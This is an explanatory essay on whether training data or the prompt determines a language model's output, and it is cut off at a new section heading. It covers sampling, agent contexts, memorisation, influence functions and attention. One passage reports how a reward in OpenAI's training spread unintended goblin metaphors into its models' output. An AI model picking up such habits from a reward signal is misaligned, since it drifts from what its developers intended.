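# Does training data or the user's prompt determine what a language model says?

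## What produces an answer, and what the dispute is about

A large language model is a program that reads text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do coding agents, which edit files and run commands for programmers. The computation uses a very large set of numbers that training left in the model and the text the model is reading. People disagree about which of these determines the output. Some hold that the training data settle a model's behaviour and that little else matters. Others hold that a model has no settled behaviour until a prompt elicits one. A third view is that the question has no answer in this form, because neither the numbers nor the text can produce anything without the other.

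The disagreement bears on practical questions, such as whether users can fix a fault by rewording the prompt or developers must retrain the model, and whether the developer or the user should be held responsible for an output that copies someone's book.

### From text to probabilities, and back to text

Software first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and the model works on the resulting sequence. In an example by the journalist Benj Edwards, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, GPT-3 (a model that OpenAI released in 2020) usually continues "Mary had a" with "little lamb", probably because its training data held thousands of copies of the rhyme. Putting "In the hospital" in front changes the continuation to something like "baby" or "series of tests". The lamb comes from training, since the prompt doesn't mention one, but three added words change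 the continuation without any change to the model.

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple units joined by links. Each link has a strength, usually called its weight, which training adjusts. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026). In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Trott compares them to knobs, like the temperature control of a shower, which the training process turns a little in response to each error in prediction.

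The first and longest stage is pre-training. The network receives a passage from a very large body of text and computes probabilities for the next token. Its penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next in the text. If the network gave "little" a probability of 0.01 after "Mary had a", the loss on that token is 4.6; at a probability of 0.8 it is 0.22. An algorithm then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats over the whole body of text. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, describe this as distribution estimation, in which the model's probabilities move towards those of the process that generated the text.

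Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text. Time (2026) reports that researchers describe it as a non-specific simulator, which developers then steer towards simulating one character, the assistant. This later work is called post-training. Developers first train the model on examples of instructions with good responses, using the same loss as in pre-training. They then have it produce responses, score those with a reward (often from a second model trained on human preferences), and adjust the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Wagner and Abend point out that the goal changes in this second step. A model that only maximised the reward would put all its probability on the single best-scoring response, so developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the pre-trained distribution.

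Post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. This supports Lin (2026), who in *Six misconceptions about large language models* rejects the idea that post-training is a layer of politeness over an untouched core. Many products also have separate filters, which a company can remove without retraining the model, but nobody can remove post-training that way.

Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. Write *w* for the weights, *c* for the context (everything the model reads when it produces a token) and *y* for the output, a sequence of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ. The model then defines

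$$p(y \mid c; w) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}; w)$$

The probability of a whole output is the probability of its first token given the context, times the probability of its second token given the context and the first token, and so on to the end. For "little lamb" after "Mary had a", this might be 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. With "In the hospital" before "Mary had a", it might be 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. These numbers are invented, but *w* is the same in both cases and only *c* differs.

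A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. A separate procedure then picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next. Greedy selection always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after reshaping them. A common way to reshape them is to raise each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a number called the temperature, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose "little" has a probability of 0.8 and "baby" and "dream" have 0.1 each. The procedure draws "little" 80% of the time at T = 1, about 97% at T = 0.5, and about 59% at T = 2. So two people can send the same text to the same model and get different answers, and neither training nor the prompt explains the difference. Lin emphasizes the difference between the distribution a model has learned and the particular sample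 somebody sees, which people often overlook when they argue about "what the model says".

### Where the weights come from

The symbol *w* hides a good deal of history. Spelled out, it is the result of a process with several inputs:

$$w = \mathrm{Train}(D, A, M, R, s)$$

Here D is the data, A the architecture (how many units there are and how they connect), M the training method, R the rewards and s the random seed. Data are by far the largest input, and an experiment by Wang, Dravid and colleagues (October 2026), reported in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, isolates their effect. They took a partly trained version of Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose training data are public, and continued its training on 10 billion tokens in two runs, one with the data unchanged and one with the word "okay" replaced by "chicken" throughout. The starting weights, recipe, data order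 and seed were the same in both. They then gave each model mathematics problems from MATH-500 and forced its response to open with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Chicken". The model trained on unedited data solved 2.4% of the problems, and on one of them it invented a question about chicken nuggets. The model trained on edited data solved 37.2%. "Okay" opens most of the worked-out reasoning in Olmo's original data at this stage, and the edit had moved that association to "chicken".

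Architecture matters at least through the model's size. *Words as Difference Makers* notes an almost law-like relation between a model's prediction loss and its number of parameters, the amount of data and the computation spent on training.

The evidence on training method comes mostly from much smaller networks. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, trained a network with a single hidden layer on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another. They compared three optimizers, the algorithms that turn errors into changes of weights. From the same starting weights, an optimizer called Shampoo produced a network that forgot less of the earlier tasks and represented its inputs more compactly than the networks trained with the other two. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies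 and the topography of the loss landscape*, also found that the choice of optimizer strongly affects which solution a network reaches. One family of methods fitted the training data more closely than the standard method but did worse on new data.

The seed sets the random starting values of the weights and the order of the training data. It usually has little effect on overall quality. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), varying both the starting weights and the data order across small models gave a standard deviation of about 0.008 in the loss. *PolyPythias* (2025), a comparison of fifty training runs, found broadly consistent behaviour, with a few outliers. Two models with similar loss can still produce different text, because they can make equally many mistakes in different places.

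Rewards are the input that outsiders most often forget. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing use of goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a single reward. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, which a system prompt switched on, and the reward meant to encourage that personality favoured responses with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, creature words rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it, even though the reward applied only with the prompt. Some of the resulting text then went into later training data, which reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so for its coding agent, Codex, the company added an instruction against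 goblins to the developer's part of the context.

### What the context holds

That last repair changed *c* but not *w*, and no user typed it. People who talk about "the prompt" often overlook the parts of the context that the user didn't write. Engineers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, list system instructions, tools, external data and the message history among the context's contents. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that the system prompt is a block of instructions written by the developer or operator, which an agent places at the front of the context on every call to the model. In a system that both converses and uses tools, the history includes the user's earlier requests, the replies to them, and some or all of the tool calls and results, according to *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026). The context also includes the model's own output. Once sampling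 has picked "baby", that word is part of what the model reads when it computes the next one.

In coding agents, the user writes hardly any of the text that the model receives. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) ran 1,886 releases of five coding agents in isolation, gave each the same one-sentence prompt, and intercepted the first request that the agent sent to its main model. In a recent release of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, the user's sentence was 0.03% of the request. Instructions from the agent's developer and definitions of the available tools filled most of the rest. The test sentence was five words long, and real prompts are often longer, so this figure is closer to a minimum than to an average.

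Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, an interactive illustration for users of Claude Code, shows a more lifelike session. About 7,850 tokens load before the user types anything: 4,200 of system prompt, 1,800 of notes about the project, and smaller amounts of memory, preferences, tool names and facts about the computer. The user then asks for a login bug to be fixed, which takes 45 tokens. The agent reads four source files, runs a search, edits two files and runs the tests. When it reports success, the context has grown to nearly 20,000 tokens, and the user's request makes up about 0.2% of it.

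Records of actual work show the same pattern. In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding-agent workloads, the median step with Claude started from 126,180 tokens of earlier context and added 857 new ones. Tools triggered most steps. *Codified Context* (2026) documents a software project that took 2,801 human prompts and 16,522 autonomous agent turns over 283 sessions. More than 80% of the human prompts were 100 words or shorter.

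All of these are coding agents, where the user supplies an extremely small share of the text. Someone who pastes a long contract into a chatbot and asks for a summary supplies a much larger share. The user's share of the text also doesn't measure their influence on the answer, since the 45 tokens about the login bug are the reason the session concerns logins. Much of the surrounding material is the same for every user of that release, so however much it shapes their results, it cannot explain why two users got different ones.

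Part of the dispute is about what "prompt" means. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, uses the word for all the text in the context window, which is the most a model can process at once (400,000 tokens for GPT-5, counting input and output). Most users use it for what they typed. The claim that the prompt determines the answer is much stronger in the users' sense than in the guide's.

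### The rival claims

The best-known case for training is a short blog post, James Betker's *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023). Betker wrote it after almost a year at OpenAI, where he had trained many generative models and noticed how alike they turned out. He argued that nearly every model with enough weights and training time ends up at the same point when trained on the same dataset. Different architectures produce the same images, and so do different methods of generating them, whether piece by piece or by gradually removing noise. He concluded that architecture, optimizer and settings do not determine how a model behaves: "It's determined by your dataset, nothing else." On this view, a name like ChatGPT or Claude refers to a dataset, not a set of weights.

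The post's concrete examples are image generators, so applying its argument to chatbots is an extrapolation. Betker was arguing against the importance of the engineering choices that laboratories spend so much time on, and he does not discuss prompts. The post is therefore not evidence that prompts hardly matter.

The opposing view is that a model has no voice of its own until something in the context picks one. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote in December 2025: "Don't think of LLMs as entities but as simulators." He thinks it is a mistake to ask a model what it thinks about a topic, because there is no "you" that has thought about it, and better to ask which group of people would be good at exploring the topic and what they would say. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), a paper about GPT-3, had already recommended predicting the response to a prompt by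 imagining the human writers whom the prompt implies. Anthropic has explored a related picture, in which the model is a simulation engine and the assistant is one person inside the simulation, but remains unsure how complete that account is.

A bolder version concerns ability as well as voice. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue that prompting first unlocked nearly every major capability credited to language models, including learning a task from a few examples and reasoning step by step. They object to prompting's reputation as alchemy and want researchers to treat it as a behavioural science of the model.

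People who hold these views still give training a large role. Karpathy's post says that if a user insists on addressing the model as "you", it takes on a personality implied by the statistics of its fine-tuning data. Post-training therefore gives the model a default voice. The 2021 paper advises prompters to start with how the model was trained. The word "unlocked" also suggests that what the prompt brought out was already in the model.

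Lin gives the fullest statement of the view that both are needed, separating the distribution fixed in the weights, the context that a product assembles, and the procedure that draws a sample. Lin traces several popular errors to confusing these three. Schlangen (2024), in *LLMs as Function Approximators*, reaches much the same view from linguistics. Schlangen describes a model as one enormous function from token sequences to probabilities. An instruction such as "write a limerick about X" picks out a smaller function inside it that takes a topic and returns a limerick. Nobody trained that smaller function separately, and nobody would have reached it without the instruction. Schlangen leaves open whether the prompt retrieves a function that is already there or induces it on the spot.

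Wang and colleagues varied both the training data and the context. With the released Olmo base model and its weights untouched, forcing the response to open with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay" raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%. When they retrained the model on data that tied "Okay" to the start of a question, the same opening cut accuracy to 0.2%, as the model wrote new questions instead of answering the one it was given. After they replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data, "Think duck duck goose" worked about as well as "Think step by step". Training therefore determines how much effect a phrase in the context can have, and these results don't show how much of the 78% came from the weights and how much from the opening.

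### Three questions in one

It is true that both the training data and the prompt determine what a language model says, but that answer is not very useful. The two sides also seem to be answering different questions, and when those questions are separated, most of the claims above are right about at least one of them.

*What fixed the function from context to output?* An ordinary user's prompt contributed nothing to the values of *w*, because the weights were set before the user arrived. Betker's claim is strongest here, though "nothing else" needs correcting. The optimizer experiments are only weak evidence against it, because Betker spoke of models with enough weights and enough training, and a network with a single hidden layer learning digits meets neither condition. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) provide some support for his condition in *Convergence and Divergence of Language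 Models under Different Random Seeds*. They found that larger models trained from different seeds became more similar again late in training, while smaller ones never did.

The goblins are a more serious problem for Betker. He described models that approximate a dataset, but the reward stage moves a model's weights towards whatever scores well. OpenAI also fed the rewarded text back in as training examples, so data explains some of the habit's later spread, but not its initial increase, which came from a score. Stretching "dataset" to include the rewards and everything the model wrote during that stage would reduce his claim to the idea that training determines the weights, which nobody disputes.

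One version of the question takes the weights as given and is about why the model produced this answer and not another it could have produced. The case for prompts is strongest here. GPT-3 had the same weights when it continued with "little lamb" as when it continued with "baby", so the weights cannot explain the difference, although they do explain why each continuation suits its context. But sampling also affects which answer comes out, and at a high temperature its effect can be large. The context, too, is often written by several people. When Codex writes a paragraph without goblins, the reason may be a developer's instruction that the user may never have seen. It is therefore close to correct to say that the context determined the output, but whether the user's prompt did depends on the product.

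*What limits the outputs that any prompt could get?* This is a question about a set. Models of this kind give every token some probability above zero, so in a strict sense any text could follow any context by a fluke, and a useful definition needs a threshold. Let C be the contexts that somebody is allowed to supply and θ the lowest probability that counts as success. The reachable set is then

$$\{\, y : p(y \mid c; w) \ge \theta \ \text{for some } c \in C \,\}$$

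The reachable set depends on both the weights, *w*, and the allowed contexts, C, so the view that training and the prompt are both needed is strongest here. Training shapes *w*. The operator shapes C by reserving part of the context for a system prompt and by filtering what users may send, and the length of the context window also limits C. Schlangen notes that a developer may want to keep some functions out of reach of any user's prompt, and that long system prompts are one way developers try to do this. The same weights can therefore have a wide reachable set for the developer and a narrower one for the public.

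A model's default behavior is a poor guide to this set. Olmo's base model scored 42% when left to open its own responses, and a version that had gone through reward training scored 75%. The base model reached 78% with the forced opening, so it could already perform at that level before any reward training, and the higher default score doesn't show that the rewards taught it to reason better. Much of the rewards' effect in these runs was to make such openings more probable.

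However, a prompt can produce some outputs only in a trivial sense. A user can get "series of tests" from GPT-3 by mentioning a hospital, but no wording will reliably get the name of a real patient who appears nowhere in the training data unless the user includes the name in the prompt, in which case the model merely repeats it.

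## What training data leave in the weights

A name that appears in the training data may still be impossible to recover from the weights. Training adjusts the weights using many passages together, rather than storing each text as a database does. Each passage changes the weights only slightly, and what remains of it depends on the changes made by the others.

### From a passage to a change in the weights

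Suppose a network in training has to predict the word "little" in "Mary had a little lamb". It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is that token's probability minus 1, so if "little" gets a probability of 0.01, the slope is −0.99. For every other token, the slope is the token's probability. Training lowers the loss by raising the score of "little" and lowering the other scores, especially for tokens to which the network gave high probabilities. If "little" had a probability of 0.8, its slope would be only −0.2, so a passage the network already predicts well usually changes the network less than a surprising one.

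The scores depend on the weights, so the training software works backwards through the layers and computes the slope of the loss for each weight. The list of all these slopes is the gradient, written ∇L. One step of training is then

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. (The optimizers that developers use refine this rule, but the principle is the same.)

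In practice, the training software averages the gradient over a large batch of text before each step. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of more than 250 studies, give typical figures of 100,000 to 4 million tokens per batch and 100,000 to 1 million steps. In a batch of 4 million tokens, a 500-token passage contributes 1/8,000 of the average. Developers also avoid repeating examples where they can, so many passages contribute to only one step, and later steps may reinforce or undo their small effect.

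Training can leave both exact wording and general patterns in the weights. If a passage recurs often enough in the training data, or if the network has spare capacity, the model may assign a high probability to the passage's exact wording. If thousands of different passages use the same grammar or the same method of long division, they change the weights in a similar direction, and the model learns the pattern without necessarily memorizing any of the passages.

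### How much a model can memorise

Researchers usually test for the first kind of trace by extraction. They give the model the beginning of a training passage and check whether it reproduces the rest word for word. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, argue that a successful extraction doesn't prove memorisation. A model that prints "cat" a thousand times on request need not have memorised anything, and a model that can do arithmetic may complete a sum it has never seen.

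They measure memorisation by compression instead. A text to which a model gives probability p can be encoded in about −log₂ p bits, so better prediction means a shorter code. Some of that saving comes from general knowledge of language, which they estimate with a second, reference model, usually a larger one trained on much more data. What the first model holds about the particular text x is the further saving:

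$$\mathrm{mem}(x) \approx \log_2 \frac{\max\{p_{\text{model}}(x),\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

If a passage takes 100 bits to encode with the reference model and 30 with the model under test, the tested model holds about 70 bits of information specific to the passage.

"How much do language models memorize?" measures how much a model can store in total by training small models, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 11 bits per token and 704 bits per sequence. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can only lower its loss by memorising them. The amount stored rose with the size of the dataset, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

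I would not be safe to treat 3.6 as a constant.

The figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach with random labels and found about 0.78 bits per weight for its own family of models. Both figures are amounts stored in actual training runs, so a better run might store more.

Even at the higher figure, 3.6 bits per weight, a large model could store only a small part of its training text. Morris's team mention a model with 8 billion weights that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. It could hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens of training data. This estimate is a long extrapolation from models with at most 20 million weights, but it would have to be too low by a factor of several hundred for the larger model to hold all its training text.

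With real text, Morris and colleagues found that extraction depended on the amount of training data. They trained models on deduplicated 64-token sequences from web pages, then gave each model the first 32 tokens. A model trained on a very small set could complete every sequence. The completion rate fell as the training set grew, and levelled off slightly above zero, at almost exactly the rate for passages the model had never seen. The remaining successes were endings that a good predictor could guess. Loss on unseen text began to improve only once the data exceeded the model's capacity. One explanation they offer is that a model without room to store passages separately has to share information between them, which leads it to generalize.

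A passage can also leave a trace that is too weak for the model to reproduce the passage. In some runs, a simple test that looked for unusually low loss identified training passages with a score of 0.97 (0.5 is chance), although extraction failed every time. This trace also fades as the amount of training data per weight grows. The team fitted a formula to their results, and it predicts that the test does no better than chance on an average passage once a model has read 100 or more tokens per weight, as current models have. They checked the formula on a model with 1.5 billion weights. It predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 for three sizes of dataset, and the measured scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96.

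These results apply to average passages that occur once. "Mary had a little lamb" occurs thousands of times, and a model could use much of its capacity to store a few such texts. A Munich court found in 2025 that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, but the average web page could still leave nothing that anyone could extract.

### Tracing an output to its sources

The most direct way to find out what a text contributed is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the results. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they replaced "okay" with "chicken" in part of Olmo's training data. Their experiment also shows that traces of the original text can remain after such an edit. The data for that stage of training no longer contained "okay", yet the retrained model still scored 38.3% on MATH-500 when its response was forced to begin with "Okay", probably because it had learned the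 association earlier in training.

Nobody can retrain a large model once for each of several billion documents to see how each one affects its output. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate without retraining how much the probability of a given output would change if a given text had slightly more weight in training.

Let J(w) be the average loss over the training data, and suppose training has found the weights that minimise it. Now give one text z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(w) + εL(z; w). At the new minimum the slope is again zero, and differentiating that condition with respect to ε gives the shift in the weights:

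$$\frac{dw}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z; w)$$

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how steeply the average loss rises as the weights move away from the minimum. Where it rises steeply, the rest of the data hold the weights in place and extra weight on z achieves little. The last step is to multiply the shift by the sensitivity of the output. For an output y in context c,

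$$I(z; y, c) = -\,\nabla \log p(y \mid c; w)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z; w)$$

A positive score means that giving z more weight in training would make the output more probable. In a model with a single weight, if the slope of z's loss is −2 and H is 4, that weight rises by 0.5 for each unit of ε. If the output's log-probability rises by 0.6 for each unit of the weight, the influence is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

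For a model with 7 billion weights, H has about 49 quintillion entries, so everyone approximates it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula also assumes a true minimum, which neural networks rarely reach, and that the usual repairs change what the score measures. Scores for single texts can also miss the effect of a group. Removing one of several thousand copies of a nursery rhyme would change the output almost not at all, even though the copies together explain it.

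Text matching is much simpler. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that takes a response from an open OLMo model and finds the longest stretches that also occur word for word in the model's roughly 4.6 trillion tokens of training data. A sorted index of the data makes the search fast enough to use during a chat, taking about 4.5 seconds for an average response. The system then keeps the stretches made of rarer words and shows the training documents that contain them. In one example, it found a step from the model's solution to a competition problem, calculating the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, in the post-training data.

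Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause. The model might have produced the same words without that document, and a document can affect an output that shares no phrase with it. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), matching is good at finding memorised facts but cannot explain how a model combined several sources in a translation or a piece of reasoning. Small changes in wording also break matches. In tests on code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first for longer snippets with renamed variables.

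Looser measures of shared vocabulary don't solve the problem. *STRIDE* (2026) compared several scoring methods with the effects of training on 256 subsets of the data, for models with up to 1.38 billion weights. Scores based on shared words had a correlation of less than 0.1 with those effects. Yet Sindlinger and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which keyword search was better than influence methods at finding documents that state a given fact. The document that states a fact may not be the one that did most to make the model produce it.

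### Facts and procedures

This difference matters most for reasoning. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) computed the influence of 5 million pre-training documents on the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple math questions, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points.

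The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question for the answer. They found it for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, they found steps of the solution in documents outside the top 500, so the answers were not simply missing from the sample.

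The documents that most influenced the mathematical answers usually showed how to solve that kind of problem. For each of the 20 slope questions put to the larger model, the 100 most influential documents included at least one that gave the method as a formula or computer code. A document that strongly influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the others, whereas a document's influence on one factual answer generally did not predict its influence on another. Each document also had less influence on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones, relative to the answers' information content.

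These findings fit the idea that models draw facts from particular texts but learn procedures from many. The main weakness is that the study sampled only 2.5 billion tokens from a far larger body of data. Ruis and colleagues concede that the models might depend on rare documents the sample missed, though they think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also left out the fine-tuning data. School arithmetic is also a modest test of reasoning.

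Later work partly supports this picture but also complicates it. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used about 10.5 billion tokens, four times as many, and put over 17,000 questions to a 7-billion-weight Olmo model. They found the scores of single documents too noisy to interpret, so they sorted the documents by topic and format into 576 groups and averaged the scores within each. Questions about everyday social situations drew on quite different groups from the other three sets of questions (correlations of 0.06 to 0.22). Those three sets correlated closely with one another (0.76 to 0.86), which a simple division between reasoning and facts would not predict, because one tested scientific reasoning and the other two tested knowledge.

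They also tested whether the groups had a causal effect. They made the model unlearn the influential groups and compared the damage with that from unlearning random material on the same topics. Unlearning the influential groups reduced accuracy on social questions by an extra 1.6 percentage points. It made little or no difference on the two knowledge tests, and on scientific reasoning the random material did slightly more damage. The causal evidence is therefore good for one of the four sets, and the effect there is small.

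Sindlinger and colleagues ran a stricter test on small models. They trained one model on the full training data and another on the same data without any sentences that had a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact like Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They therefore knew which sentences had taught the property and could check whether influence scores picked them out. On average the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but many did not have the property.

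Some of those may be real indirect evidence. Sindlinger's team describe an earlier experiment by Misra and Mahowald, who deleted phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training data and found that models still learned the construction from related ones. Learning facts seems to depend more on direct mentions, since other retraining studies found that removing or disguising mentions of a person or place makes models worse at learning facts about it. How often a fact occurs in the training data also affects how likely a model is to keep to it when the prompt contradicts it.

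### Do similar data produce similar answers?

Betker claimed that large enough models trained on the same dataset end up behaving the same way. Companies keep their datasets secret, so outsiders can't test this directly on commercial chatbots, but they can test whether the chatbots give similar answers.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave language models 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each from every model. They report 25 models in detail. They used software to turn each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe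 a range of phone cases. Responses from a single model were also similar to each other, averaging above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

Much of the similarity measured in the original study was the effect of a shared prompt, though some convergence remains. Responses to unrelated prompts score only about 0.1, but two answers to the same prompt share a topic and usually a format, so they would be fairly similar whoever wrote them. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) took responses from 43 of the original models and selected pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with about 61% of the pairs in the original study.

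On some prompts, the models still agree closely. Of 2,150 metaphors about time from the 43 models, 90.2% used a river, and the next most common image, a thief, appeared in 4.5%. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

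However large the similarity really is, it can't show whether Betker is right. The companies draw on much of the same web, but they also use similar post-training methods, which select a similar sort of assistant, and many train on synthetic text, which is written by models. If one company's model learns from the output of another's, the two will agree even if they were trained on different web pages. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and synthetic text as possible explanations and say that the causes remain unclear. The result could also count against Betker if the companies' datasets turn out to differ greatly, because those differences would have had little effect on these answers.

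A proper test would keep the data fixed and vary everything else, then vary only the data. The "chicken" experiment is a good example of the second half. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel's comparison of random seeds covers a small part of the first. No one has published either half for models of the size that people use, with post-training included.

The convergence also depends partly on the prompt's wording. When Schaeffer's team told 15 models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea fell from 48% of classifiable responses to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

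### Why a perfect trace would still need the prompt

Even an exact list of every training text's influence on an output would apply only to that output and that prompt, because the context c appears in the formula. Changing c changes how sensitive the output is to each weight, which changes the score of every text. Copies of the nursery rhyme would presumably rank near the top for "little lamb" after "Mary had a", but they would do little to explain "baby" after "In the hospital, Mary had a".

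The same text can even help a model with one set of questions and hinder it with another, so its influence has to be measured separately for each set. Matlin and colleagues compared 576 groups of documents and found that documents about literature in a customer support format helped most with questions about social situations, scoring 16 standard deviations above zero. The same documents scored 7.3 standard deviations below zero for questions about the social sciences.

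An influence score therefore helps explain an output's probability in a given context. It can't divide the credit between training and prompt, because it compares different training data under the same prompt. In the model that Wang and colleagues retrained, "chicken" still meant a bird or a food in other contexts. The word's new link with mathematical reasoning was in the weights whatever the context, but it raised the model's score only when the word began a response.

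## How the context acts inside the model

GPT-3 uses the same weights to continue "Mary had a" and "In the hospital, Mary had a", so the change from a lamb to a baby in its continuation must arise during the model's computation. GPT-3 and most other language models are transformers, a type of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. In a transformer, information passes from one token to another only through a step called attention, so any effect that "hospital" has on the word after "a" must go through that step.

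### One token in one layer

The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers from a table that training filled in. In the 2017 design, each vector had 512 numbers, and the model added a second vector to mark the token's position in the text. Each position keeps its own vector through all the layers, and every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream. Much later layers can use what an early layer added, unless a layer in between cancels it.

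An attention layer contains several heads, which work side by side and add up their results. Training gives each head three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, and the head multiplies a token's vector x by each of them:

$$q = W_Q x, \qquad k = W_K x, \qquad v = W_V x$$

These are the token's query, key and value. To update the position of "a", the head compares the query of "a" with the key of every token up to and including "a". The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The head divides each dot product by √d, where d is the length of a key. A function called softmax then turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total. Finally, the head averages the tokens' values using these attention weights. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of Q,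 K and V, the whole operation is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Vaswani's team divided the dot products by √d, where d is the number of dimensions in each vector, because dot products tend to grow with d. They suspected that without the division, softmax would put almost all the weight on one token, leaving very small gradients for training.

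As an invented example, suppose d is 4 and we ignore every token except "hospital", "Mary" and "a". If the query of "a" has dot products of 4, 2 and 0 with their keys, dividing by √d, which is 2, gives 2, 1 and 0, and softmax turns these into attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose also that one entry of the value vector is 3 for "hospital" and 0 for the other two. The weighted average for that entry is 0.67 × 3, or about 2. Without "In the hospital", the weights on "Mary" and "a" become 0.73 and 0.27, and the entry becomes 0, even though the three matrices stay the same.

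A fourth matrix converts the head's result back to the full length, and the model adds it to the residual stream. Next comes a feed-forward layer, which multiplies the vector by a matrix, replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

(Newer models use variants of this formula.) The feed-forward layer applies the same matrices to each position separately, so other tokens can affect its output at a position only through what attention has already added there. GPT-3 repeats this pair of steps 96 times. A last matrix then turns the final vector at "a" into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

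Training thus fixes the matrices, and the attention weights depend on the text. But they depend on the matrices too. Elhage and colleagues write a head's attention pattern in a single step, with x now standing for the vectors of all the tokens:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(x^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x)$$

The product in the middle is the same for every user. In a model with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers, we can even calculate in advance how strongly any token in the vocabulary would draw on any other, and which next tokens this would make more probable. Training fixes this whole table of values, and the context selects entries from it. Nobody could write such a table for a deep model, because the vectors that reach the later layers already depend on all the text so far.

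A mask prevents each position in the context from using later ones, because the model is trained to predict the next token, which it could otherwise read. The blogger nostalgebraist adds, in *information flow in transformers*, that a position at a given layer can read only what earlier positions had computed by that layer. (Software normally stores those results in a key–value cache instead of computing them again.) A question placed before a document can therefore affect the vectors computed for the document, but a question placed after it cannot.

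### Copying what came next last time

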